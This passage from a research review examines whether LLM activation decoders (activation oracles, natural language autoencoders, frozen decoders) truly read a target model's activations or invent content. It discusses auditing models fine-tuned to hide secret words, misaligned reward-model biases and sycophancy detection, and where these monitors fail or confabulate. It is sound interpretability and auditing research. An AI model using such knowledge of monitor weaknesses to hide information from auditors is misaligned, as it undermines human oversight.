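Qwen predicts Llama's behaviour considerably better than Llama does. Li and colleagues therefore compare each explainer's scores on the two models instead, and find that each does better on itself than on the other. This is a weaker claim, because the two models may not be equally hard to predict. But difficulty alone can't explain the pattern, because if Qwen were simply the easier target, Llama should also have scored higher on Qwen than on itself. The models do seem to have an advantage in predicting themselves, but the difference in their general ability has a larger effect.

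A larger experiment found no advantage in a model predicting its own behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For each target model, both were trained on the same 23,944 examples with the same settings. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new cases per target, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. All four trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

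Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's, which came from the same two models. The effect may be fragile, since earlier work by Binder and colleagues had also found no advantage with hints in a different pair of models. Or a model may have to learn in general how the target behaves before it can benefit from any private signal. This takes few examples with hints, but with thousands of varied edits, both models may still have been learning this when training ended.

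They also tried something close to a soft version of freezing, using a penalty to keep the trained Qwen model's ordinary behaviour almost identical to the original's. The remaining difference was about as small as the one caused by compressing the weights to 4 bits. Predictions did not improve. This counts against the idea that drift was hiding a self-advantage, but we can infer little from it about cases where an advantage is known to exist.

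Other behavioural results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model from another family that gave the same answer, even when the other model is stronger. But Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Song and colleagues that models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, no better than they predict other models'.

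All of these tests give the explainer the prompt, and often the reply, as ordinary text rather than injecting an activation. The explainer can therefore predict its own behaviour by working through the prompt again, which Singh and colleagues call self-simulation. An activation decoder usually can't do this, because it gets a vector and a question but not the text that produced the vector. So how well a model predicts its own behaviour doesn't show how well it would read its own activations.

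A task built from a model's activations may not test whether the model can read them. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from its own internal state. A simple classifier given only the input's word embeddings predicted these labels as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues constructed labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. A fair comparison between decoders needs the same check, since two models may score alike only because both can guess the answer from the topic.

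### Does a fine-tuned decoder describe the target or itself?

If a model does have special access to itself, fine-tuning could lead the decoder to describe its own changed state instead of the target's, a subtler problem than lost accuracy. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in behaviour prediction, and they regard it as good news.

They start with a model $M_0$, usually Qwen3-8B, and record how its answers change when they remove a hint. They then train the model to give these recorded changes as explanations, while a second term keeps its behaviour close to the original:

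$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $q$ asks how the answer would change, $e$ is the recorded explanation, and $y$ is the model's ordinary answer to a prompt $x$. The model's behaviour still drifts somewhat during training, so afterwards its explanations can be judged against either what $M_0$ did, which the training data describes, or what the trained model now does.

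The explanations fit the trained model better. Where the two standards disagree, the explanations match the model's current behaviour in 79% of cases with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to predict, they trained a fresh copy of $M_0$ to explain it. The copy got 78.5% right, compared with about 88% for the drifted model explaining itself.

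Even when all the training explanations were based on Llama's behaviour, which matches Qwen's in only 53% of cases, the trained Qwen model still described its own behaviour better than Llama's. This coupling is useful for someone who wants a model to report on itself. Belinda Li had listed outdated training labels as an open problem for self-explanation, and coupling means researchers may not have to regenerate them constantly. But someone who uses a decoder to study a different, fixed model needs the decoder to follow the labels, which describe that model, rather than its own behaviour.

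Current activation decoders probably don't suffer much from this coupling. Without the term that preserves behaviour, the effect reverses, and explanations fit $M_0$ better than they fit the trained model. Activation oracles have no such term, and the penalty in NLA training keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't tie the decoder to the target's behaviour. With LoRA, coupling was absent up to rank 80 and appeared from rank 96, while published oracles have used rank 64. The account is incomplete, however. Guo and colleagues expected coupling to need explanations that agree with the model's current behaviour, but at high learning rates the model drifted far from its origin and coupling became stronger.

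Their experiments also don't inject activations. When given a hint question, the trained model can process it with its new weights and report the outcome. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they patched activations between prompts. The effects on the model's answer and on its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 after training without the behaviour term. An activation decoder instead receives a vector from the unchanged target model, so the new weights can affect only how the decoder interprets that vector.

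Changes to the decoder's weights could still greatly affect how accurately it describes the target's activations. For example, fine-tuning might alter the effect of a direction so that adding it makes the decoder more cautious, while it still makes the target more cheerful. Describing that direction as "caution" would then be wrong for the target, even though it fits the decoder. Researchers could look for such directions by adding the same vectors to both models and selecting those with different effects, then check which model's effect the descriptions match. A strictly frozen decoder would respond identically to the target under the same conditions, so changed weights could not cause this error.

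## Does the description come from the activation, the input text or the decoder's own knowledge?

A strictly frozen decoder can't misread a direction because of changed weights, but it shares the target's factual knowledge, so it can add facts that the activation doesn't contain. Fine-tuned decoders can do this too. Millicent Li and colleagues make the most thorough sceptical case in a paper they released in September 2025 and revised for ICML 2026.

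It helps to write the process as two steps. The target $T$ turns a text $x$ into an activation $h$, and the decoder $D$ uses $h$ to answer a question $q$:

$$h = T(x), \qquad \text{answer} = D(h, q).$$

For a fixed text, the activation $h$ changes only if the target model changes. Any information in $h$ that isn't in the text must therefore come from the target's weights. Detecting it requires questions whose answers depend on those weights and that the decoder can't answer from its own weights.

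### Answering without the activation

Li and colleagues began with factual questions that earlier papers had used to test decoders. For example, the target processes a phrase about a New Zealand coin, and the decoder has to name the country's currency. Five other kinds of question cover the origins of foods, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and the constellations of stars. They reran untrained injection and the LatentQA decoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Ministral-8B-Instruct, a similar model from Mistral. They then gave an unmodified copy of each model the original text and the question, with no activation.

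They also tried *text inversion*, in which a separate model recovers the input text from the activations and an unmodified model then answers the questions using that text. The table gives averages over the six kinds of question.

| What the answering model receives | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 64% | 68% |
| Activations at every token, fine-tuned decoder | 64% | 61% |
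| Text recovered from the activations at every token | 64% | 68% |
| One activation, untrained decoder | 38% | 27% |
| Text recovered from one activation | 31% | 22% |

On average, the fine-tuned decoder did no better with the activations than a model that had only the text. On Llama, the decoder did better on athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and positions (66% against 59%) but worse on foods (45% against 58%). Even its lead on athletes may come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, because unmodified chat models often use those tokens for a preamble.

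The scoring favored the untrained decoder, which made one attempt for each of the 32 layers where the researchers could inject the activation and needed only one correct attempt. With one injection layer, its average on Llama falls to about 10%, well below the 31% from recovered text. The 38% average is also unstable. It rose to 49% when Li and colleagues ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, though that is still far below the text-only score.

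None of this proves that the fine-tuned decoder works by recovering the text. We should expect a tie whether the decoder reads the currency from the activation or remembers it, so we can't use these questions to determine which it does, and high scores on them aren't evidence of privileged information.

### How much text an activation holds

Li and colleagues trained the inverters on 8.8 million passages from a web-search collection. Given layer-15 activations at every token, the inverter reproduced unfamiliar text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original. A decoder that receives activations from every token therefore has access to nearly all of the input text.

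With one activation, the best inverter for Llama scored only 13. It usually kept the structure of the text but lost the details. It turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year, and changed a release date of May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003. A single activation therefore makes text inversion harder, but a decoder can still recover the general topic and guess the details.

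*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses text inversion deliberately. Its trained decoder reconstructs the input text, and a separate model answers questions from that reconstruction, without access to the original text or the activation. Users can easily check the source of an answer by reading the passage it came from. But the method can convey only what the reconstruction contains, and the decoder is trained to match the input, so it will probably miss anything the target model has inferred that isn't in the input text.

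### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues built *PersonaQA*, a test whose answers are not in the input text. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and had other language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each. They fine-tuned the target on these texts. The target then reads only "My name is", followed by the person's name, and the decoder, which has never seen the biographies, answers questions about that person.

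The dataset has three versions. In the first, the details fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version swaps the details among the people, so the same man comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, including the words, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows average accuracy for Llama.

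| Version | Text only | Fine-tuned decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 15% | 33% | 23% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fine-tuned decoder probably does not read the target's new knowledge, although the first row alone would suggest that it does. The evidence against this is the second row, since the target learned the shuffled facts from just as many texts. The untrained decoder's 12% comes mostly from sports and board games, which have few common answers, and it again had 32 attempts. A text-only model that also had 32 attempts averaged 8%.

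Li and colleagues then graded the decoder's answers about the shuffled target against the original, plausible details. For countries, the fine-tuned decoder's accuracy rose from 3% to 94%. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the decoder answered Pakistan. They conclude that the decoder was using its own knowledge.

That explanation is probably right, but another is possible. Fine-tuning on the biographies may not have erased what the target already associated with the name. If its activation on "My name is Mohammad Aziz" still encodes that the name is typically Pakistani, then "Pakistan" is a fair reading of that activation, although it misses the new fact.

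The zeros in the fantasy version have a similar problem. The target could recall about 70% of the invented facts when prompted with phrases such as "x is from". But a model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it every time it reads the name, so the activation may not have contained Zephyrball. Even if it did, the decoder would have had to spell a word it had never encountered. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

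### A probe, and a decoder that learned the vocabulary

To test whether the activations contained the facts, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. After the target had learned about all 200, they trained a linear probe on the activations for 160 people and tested it on the other 40. Its accuracy averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. The probe had no information about these 40 people except their activations, so the activations do seem to contain some of the invented facts. The signal is weak, perhaps partly because the target could recall only 20% of the countries.

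Comparing this 25% with the decoders' zero would be misleading, because the zero comes from the smaller set, which has more possible answers. An earlier version of the paper also reported zero for decoders on the larger set. In the ICML version, the researchers fine-tuned the decoder first on biographies of the 160 people and then on LatentQA. On the other 40 people, it averaged 24%, about the same as the probe.

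A further experiment casts doubt on the decoder's apparent success. The same decoder received activations from an ordinary Llama, which had never learned about any of the invented people. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one averaged 27%, presumably by recovering the names and supplying facts it had learned itself.

The 24% and the 27% aren't strictly comparable, because the decoder hadn't learned about the people in the first test but, according to the researchers, had learned about those in the second. The 24% could come from reading the target's activations or from guessing among ten familiar answers, some of which may be more common than others. Running the same 40 names through an ordinary Llama would help determine which. The result still shows that a decoder with more knowledge than its target will attribute that knowledge to the target.

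The description can also take content from the question put to the decoder. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to the decoder's prompt. For the New Zealand coin, when they tentatively suggested the forint, the fine-tuned decoder's output corrected this to the New Zealand dollar. When they used the same activations but wrote that the currency must be the shekel, the output confirmed that it was "indeed the Shekel".

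### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tested their more broadly trained oracles on PersonaQA. The original data was not public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with guidance from its creators, using 100 people and 500 texts about each. They chose this version because it breaks the link between names and details while keeping answers that a pre-trained model can write. As in the audits, the oracle had trained only on activations from the original model.

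On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%. The researchers don't know why Claude did so much better. It may have learned the biographies differently, or fully fine-tuning its oracle may have helped. The variety of training tasks doesn't seem to be the reason, since every Claude decoder they trained did about equally well.

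These scores are low, but the best achievable score is unknown because most answers occur only three to five times among the 100 people, too few to train a probe for comparison. The targets' own accuracy also depended on the question format. They correctly answered more than 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to guessing. The Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the targets on the yes/no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an oracle may be able to use information that the target cannot reliably use in that format.

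The 14% score is reasonable evidence that some of the target's new knowledge gets through. The evidence would be stronger with the control that undermined the other decoder, which runs the same names through a model that never learned the biographies. Shuffling preserves how common each answer is, so an oracle that has learned to guess popular sports and foods could beat an untrained decoder without using any information about the person. If the oracle's score dropped to about 5% with the original model as the target, such guessing would not explain the 14%.

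### Which results exclude text inversion

Other experiments described earlier address text inversion more convincingly, though some only appear to rule it out. For each result, the table lists the simplest explanation that doesn't require privileged information.

| Result | Explanation without privileged information |
|---|---|
| Currency of a country in the text | Recover the country and remember its currency |
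| Persona set in a hidden system prompt | Recover part of the system prompt |
| Instruction encoded in base64 | Recover the encoded string and decode it |
| Secret word, with a decoder from the original model | None apparent |
| User's gender, with a decoder from the original model | Guess, which would be right half the time |
| Topic of harmful fine-tuning, from differences between activations | None apparent, since both models read the same text |
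| Reward-model biases, with a decoder from the misaligned model | Remember them from the decoder's own starting weights |
| Unstated author in a two-hop question, with a frozen decoder | Recover the title and remember the author |

Karvonen and colleagues say that none of their three kinds of secret can be recovered from the prompt alone, but the base64 case is debatable. Its prompt contains the whole instruction in encoded form, and a 70-billion-parameter model might decode it without the target's activations. Pan and colleagues' persona test has a related weakness, since anyone who could read the system prompt would know the answer.

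The secret-word tests are the clearest evidence that descriptions don't come only from the input text and the decoder's own knowledge. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the word the decoder names tends to change with the fine-tuned copy of the target it is reading, even though the text is identical. The text $x$ and decoder $D$ are fixed and only the target $T$ varies, so the difference must come from the target's weights.

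These results are compatible with the scores of zero on fantasy names. The secret words are ordinary ones such as "moon", which the decoder already represents, whereas "Zephyrball" is new to it. A decoder may be able to report which of its own concepts an activation contains, but not a concept it lacks. If so, Li and colleagues are right that decoders depend on shared knowledge, but that knowledge can be of vocabulary rather than of the fact in question.

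Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B infer hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The model received either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the request they tried. A decoder that only recovered the input text would be unlikely to produce this improvement.

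Even so, the clues to the writer's native language are all in the essay. A stronger model might infer the language from the essay alone, in which case the information wouldn't count as privileged. Some of the inference may also come from the decoder, since training by reconstruction could have taught it to state things that the original Qwen3-8B doesn't. The experiment shows that the descriptions are useful to Qwen3-8B, but it is weaker evidence about which network inferred the native language.

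Comparing two decoders on the same activation can show how much a description depends on the decoder. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes such a comparison between an NLA and a released activation oracle that was given one general request. Their answers shared only a minority of concepts. Both could be accurate, because an activation contains far more than one description can cover, but the decoder evidently strongly influences what gets mentioned.

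### Decoders that start from the fine-tuned target

An auditor studying a fine-tuned model can build the decoder from the original model or from the fine-tuned one. The original model's weights don't contain the facts learned in fine-tuning, so a correct answer about them is good evidence that they came from the activation. A decoder built from the fine-tuned model has the right vocabulary and often scores higher, but its weights already contain those facts, so it could state them without reading them from the activation.

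Li and colleagues measured the difference with the shuffled personas and untrained injection. The target read a person's name, and the decoder had to give a detail such as that person's favourite food. When both models were the ordinary Llama, accuracy was 1% to 3%, depending on the layer. When only the target had learned the shuffled facts, accuracy was 2% to 3%. When the decoder had learned them too, accuracy rose to 19% to 35%.

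In another experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the task. The target read a list of details ending in "Their name is", and the decoder had to name the person. The full name appeared in 15% to 19% of cases when the decoder had learned the shuffled facts, but never when it had learned only the plausible version, although that decoder had seen all the names. The second decoder sometimes produced part of the name, in 3% of cases at layer 20, rising to 14% at the final layers. By then the target is about to write the first name, so the decoder only has to finish the prediction. They remark that the logit lens would be a simpler tool for that.

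Building the decoder from the target may also cause problems if the target has been trained to withhold information. A Taboo model is fine-tuned never to write its secret word, so a frozen decoder would presumably avoid the word too. An oracle built from the original model has not been trained to avoid it.

A decoder from an unrelated model family would separate the two sources more cleanly, and Li and colleagues recommend using one in future tests. Their own attempt mostly failed. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged 8% on the factual questions, compared with 64% for a decoder built from Llama. In one case it answered that paella comes from Japan. They say inadequate training may be the cause. The much better results of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* suggest that a learned mapping would help.

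### What a frozen decoder hides

The experiments so far work by giving the target and the decoder different knowledge. For any one fact, there are four possible combinations.

| | Decoder lacks the fact | Decoder has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Target lacks the fact** | A correct answer is a guess | A correct answer comes from the decoder |
| **Target has the fact** | A correct answer comes from the activation | A correct answer could come from either |

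A strictly frozen decoder has the same weights as its target, so only the top-left and bottom-right cells are possible. This removes the mismatch found with other decoders, but also the means of finding out where an answer came from. Freezing prevents the description from drawing on associations learned during decoder training, but it can still draw on the decoder's original knowledge.

This matters for the best evidence that frozen decoders can read ordinary activations, the two-hop questions of Pepper and colleagues. One of their examples is about the birthplace of the author of The Republic. Even if the vector encodes only the book, the decoder could supply Plato from its own knowledge. When asked what the vector means, it might naturally reply "the philosopher who wrote The Republic".

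This explanation is possible for every question Pepper and colleagues used. They kept only those for which the model could already identify the bridge entity, and the decoder is the same model, so it can identify the entity too.

Their linear probes also found most of the intermediate entities, but this doesn't show that the activations encoded those entities. A probe can't work out who wrote a book, but these probes map an activation into the space of a text-embedding model, where "The Republic" and "Plato" are probably neighbours. Each probe had ten attempts at each position, as the decoder did, so a probe that had found only the book could well have Plato among its ten nearest entries.

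Three controls would help. The first is to inject the book's vector from a prompt that doesn't contain the two-hop question. The target could process "The librarian put The Republic back on the shelf", where nothing depends on the author, and the decoder would describe the activation at the title. If the decoder named Plato as often as before, the original result would be no evidence of two-hop reasoning. The description could still be correct, since the target may represent Plato whenever it processes the title. If the decoder named Plato clearly more often with the two-hop question, the target's processing of that question must have contributed to the result.

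The second control uses a decoder that lacks the fact. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same invented book, with Maria Silva as the author in one and Ahmed Hassan in the other. Both copies would read the same two-hop question, and the original model, with its usual trained mapping, would describe their activations. If it named the right author for each copy, the result would belong in the bottom-left cell. The names should be ordinary, so that the test doesn't repeat the problem with Zephyrball. This decoder would no longer count as frozen, because its weights would differ slightly from each target's, but the mapping and the rest of the method could stay unchanged.

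The third control swaps the roles. The original model reads the question about the invented book, and a copy that has learned who wrote it decodes the activation. Any mention of Maria Silva would then come from the decoder, and how often she is mentioned would show how much of the ordinary two-hop result the decoder could have supplied on its own.

### Arithmetic in a single forward pass

Arithmetic has an advantage over factual recall as a test, because target models often get it wrong. A decoder that reads the target's intermediate steps should include the target's mistake in its description, while a decoder that recovers the problem and solves it independently may describe correct steps that the target never took.

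A test in 2026 applied this idea to the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The targets received about 900 competition problems for school students and had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer. Some of the results look promising. Asked for the slope of the line through $(6, 9)$ and $(-1, -5)$, Gemma correctly answered 2, and the description contained the slope formula and the unsimplified fraction:

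$$\frac{9 - (-5)}{6 - (-1)} = \frac{14}{7} = 2.$$

Such cases were rare. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45. The Qwen NLA did much worse.

| What the description contains | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: the target's answer somewhere | 84% | 78% |
| Correct answers: that answer singled out from others | 42% | 44% |
| Correct answers: at least a hint of suitable working | 76% | 60% |
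| Correct answers: reasonably coherent working | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong answers: the target's answer somewhere | 47% | 38% |
| Wrong answers: at least a hint of working that leads to it | 14% | 21% |
| Wrong answers: reasonably coherent working | 1 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

We would expect the contrast between right and wrong answers if the decoder worked out the intermediate steps itself, since it's easier to invent steps towards a correct answer than towards a strange one. But the target model may also have guessed when it got a problem wrong, in which case there would be no intermediate steps for the decoder to find.

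In one case, the description seemed to show why Gemma gave a wrong answer. The problem was to find the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the resulting vector, it answered 6.

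Two checks weakened this finding. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the description. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for steering, a vector taken from another problem chosen at random corrected the answer about 15% of the time, so almost any vector might have worked.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements, without access to the activations. The reconstructor usually rebuilt the activation less accurately from a single fake than from the real description, but the best of ten fakes worked as well as the real one. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the decoder has read the target's reasoning, because a plausible made-up description can produce the same error.

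These reconstructions are too coarse to capture details of this kind. The researchers took a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar will buy and varied the price. For all three NLAs, the average activation across the variants was closer to a typical variant's activation than the NLA's reconstruction was, so the fraction of variance explained was below zero. Gemma's reconstructions still changed with the price.

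The clearest case of a decoder solving a problem itself involved an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given the activations over the problem text, the oracle reliably produced step-by-step solutions that ended in the right answer. It did so about as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong.

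## How often do decoders invent content, and how can it be caught?

Decoders sometimes make fluent claims that are false or unsupported by the activation. Researchers call this hallucination or confabulation, and both those who use frozen decoders and those who fine-tune them acknowledge that their own decoders do it. Pepper and colleagues argue that a frozen decoder should be less prone to it, because training only a small mapping leaves little room to learn false associations.

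### How much room a small mapping leaves

Fine-tuning adds millions of parameters that can store links between kinds of activation and kinds of answer, but Pepper and colleagues write that the mapping $\alpha h + b$ "cannot learn input-dependent patterns".

This is true of the mapping alone, but less clearly true of the mapping and decoder together. The decoder is nonlinear, so a constant shift can change its response to one vector more than its response to another. Take a single unit $g(x) = \max(0, x)$ with the inputs 1 and −1. Adding a bias of 2 to both inputs doubles the difference between the outputs:

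$$g(1) - g(-1) = 1, \qquad g(1+2) - g(-1+2) = 2.$$

In a real decoder, a bias could similarly trigger a tendency the frozen model already has, and the effect could vary by input. But 4,097 numbers can't hold tens of thousands of separate associations, so they can't store a lookup table like the one the full-rank mapping learned.

The argument doesn't account for the frozen model's tendency, as a chat model, to complete "The meaning of X is" with a definition whatever X is. Training the mapping does nothing to reduce this tendency, because every vector in the training data has a label other than "nothing recognisable".

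The bias also supplies a default description, which can be very specific. Pepper and colleagues injected a vector of zeros through mappings trained on the same Wikipedia topics for three models. Llama-3.1-8B tended to describe Russian writers and Soviet film-makers, Qwen-2.5-7B the Beatles and Elton John, and Qwen-2.5-14B Ebola outbreaks and the extinction of the dinosaurs. If a weak vector in Llama produces a description of a Russian novelist, there is therefore reason to suspect that it came from the bias.

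Too little bias also causes errors. At strength 0.5, where the bias dominates, 12.6% of the texts generated with the mapping trained on capitalised labels activated the feature. The share rose to 42.8% at strength 2.1 and fell to 24.6% at 5.5, where the vector overwhelms the bias.

The closest measure of how often a frozen decoder invents content is the share of features for which all six descriptions fail. For Llama-3.3-70B, this share was about 17% with a trained mapping and 38% without one. Some of the failed descriptions may be correct but hard to turn into a text that activates the feature.

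### Vague answers and repeated numbers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ran the most critical tests of fine-tuned decoders in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They tried the released oracles on more ordinary behaviour, mostly Qwen3-32B reasoning through problems, because earlier tests had relied heavily on target models fine-tuned to hide something.

The oracle answered 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning, and a Claude Opus judge rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. A typical vague answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem. Specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

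Jakkli and colleagues then designed three tests in which recovering nearby text would not help the oracle. In the first, the target had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately, and the oracle had to predict the number. The oracle kept predicting "10" or "12", even when the true answer was −8,369 or 138. The researchers didn't check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers.

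The second test used 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one lacking a necessary fact. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the reasoning on either version. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

| What the target was processing | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem, its own reasoning | 59% |
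| Incomplete problem, its own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the phrase copied from the first case | 57% |

The first and third cases differ in their earlier text but have identical tokens at the point where the activations are read. The oracle gave both the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. It also reported a gap in most of the complete problems. According to the detailed results, it never identified the missing fact, but the summary of the same work lists one success in 54.

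This is fairly strong evidence that the oracle was guessing, but it doesn't show that the activations contained the answer. Activations over a neutral phrase may hold little information about a gap in the problem, and a probe trained on them would have helped settle this. Bauer and colleagues later included the same kind of test in AObench, and their improved oracle did significantly better on it.

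In the third test, for sycophancy, the oracle's AUROC was 0.60 over the full reply. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training examples. The oracle's habit of answering "No" doesn't seem to explain its low AUROC, although Bauer and colleagues blame that habit for the poor result. The sample, along with the different target model, is a likelier reason for the gap between 0.60 and the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues report. If the 0.60 comes from the ten sycophantic and ten ordinary replies that Jakkli and colleagues describe, its standard error is about 0.13.

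The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack. Across 2,300 cases, about 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but this fell to about 5% after the researchers removed answers that a language model could give from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they also edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of these, but each time it repeated a word from just before the position where the activations were read.

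These tests mostly supplied only a few activations. Bauer and colleagues found that decoders invent less as they receive more activations, roughly in proportion, so supplying more might have given better results. Oracles can also detect things that readers of the model's output miss. When Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected it before a language model could find any change in the output.

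### The question as a source of content

An oracle's answer depends partly on how the question is worded. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one of the rewordings that changed scores replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a leading question about whether the assistant had acted "out of ethical concern".

Their oracles also gave confident false explanations without such a hint. When asked about a reply to a request concerning electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such answers harder to assess than an NLA's errors, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question. They had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

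### Does the oracle know when it is guessing?

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests several ways to estimate how much an oracle's answer can be trusted, using the Taboo task with 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
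|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

The confidence number an oracle writes doesn't help identify wrong answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement among samples works much better and needs no list of answers. When the secret word was "blue", for example, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, but the agreement scores were 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

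Scoring a list of candidates instead of taking free-text answers also raised the oracles' accuracy, from 22% to 59% for Gemma-2-9B. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle often wrote "secret" or "password" instead, sometimes copying the word from the question. So oracles sometimes invent an answer even when they have information about the correct one. But an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates, so they can't use this method.

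Agreement can serve as a filter. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item on the Taboo task, where single answers were right 46.6% of the time, and kept only the items on which at least eight answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, with 94.3% of them correct. The filter therefore kept roughly

$$\frac{0.194 \times 0.943}{0.466} \approx 39\%$$

of the right answers and discarded the rest. That may be a good trade for an auditor who would otherwise follow many false leads.

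This kind of filter can't catch an error that the oracle makes consistently, so the repeated "10" and "12" in the arithmetic test might well pass it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes the same danger in oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts. When these oracles fail, they are usually confident.

### False claims in NLA descriptions

An NLA writes several paragraphs about each activation, so it has more chances to be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the NLA's output and compare them with the text. The text supported roughly 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text.

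The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction training doesn't directly encourage decoders to invent content, though it doesn't stop them from doing so.

Results were less reassuring for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B in the 2026 robustness study that planted Carthage in the warm-start summaries. With normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims and gave partial credit. For a blog post about gym training, the normally trained NLA described equipment for elderly and disabled people, but correctly identified the unfinished word "exer" at the end.

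This did not show in the reconstruction scores. The normally trained Qwen NLA explained 70% of the variance. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained only about 61%, yet it made true claims far more often. The two studies used different texts and judges, but grading differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap in accuracy.

### One false claim and seven checks

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how hard it can be to catch a plausible error. The text is about Korean historical records. The NLA's descriptions include the claims that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, mentions a figure named Jungjong, and refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The last claim is false, because the text doesn't name that source. The mistake is easy to make because the *Sillok* is the dynasty's official annals and probably the best-known set of Korean historical records.

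When a decoder invents a detail about the input text, searching that text exposes the error at once. This is the most reliable check, but it works only for claims about the input. It can't test a claim that the model suspects it is being evaluated or plans to deceive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their false-claim rates don't cover such claims.

The second check uses the reconstructor $R$. One deletes a claim $c$ from the description $z$ and measures how much worse the reconstruction of the activation $h$ becomes:

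$$\Delta_c = \lVert h - R(z \setminus c)\rVert^2 - \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

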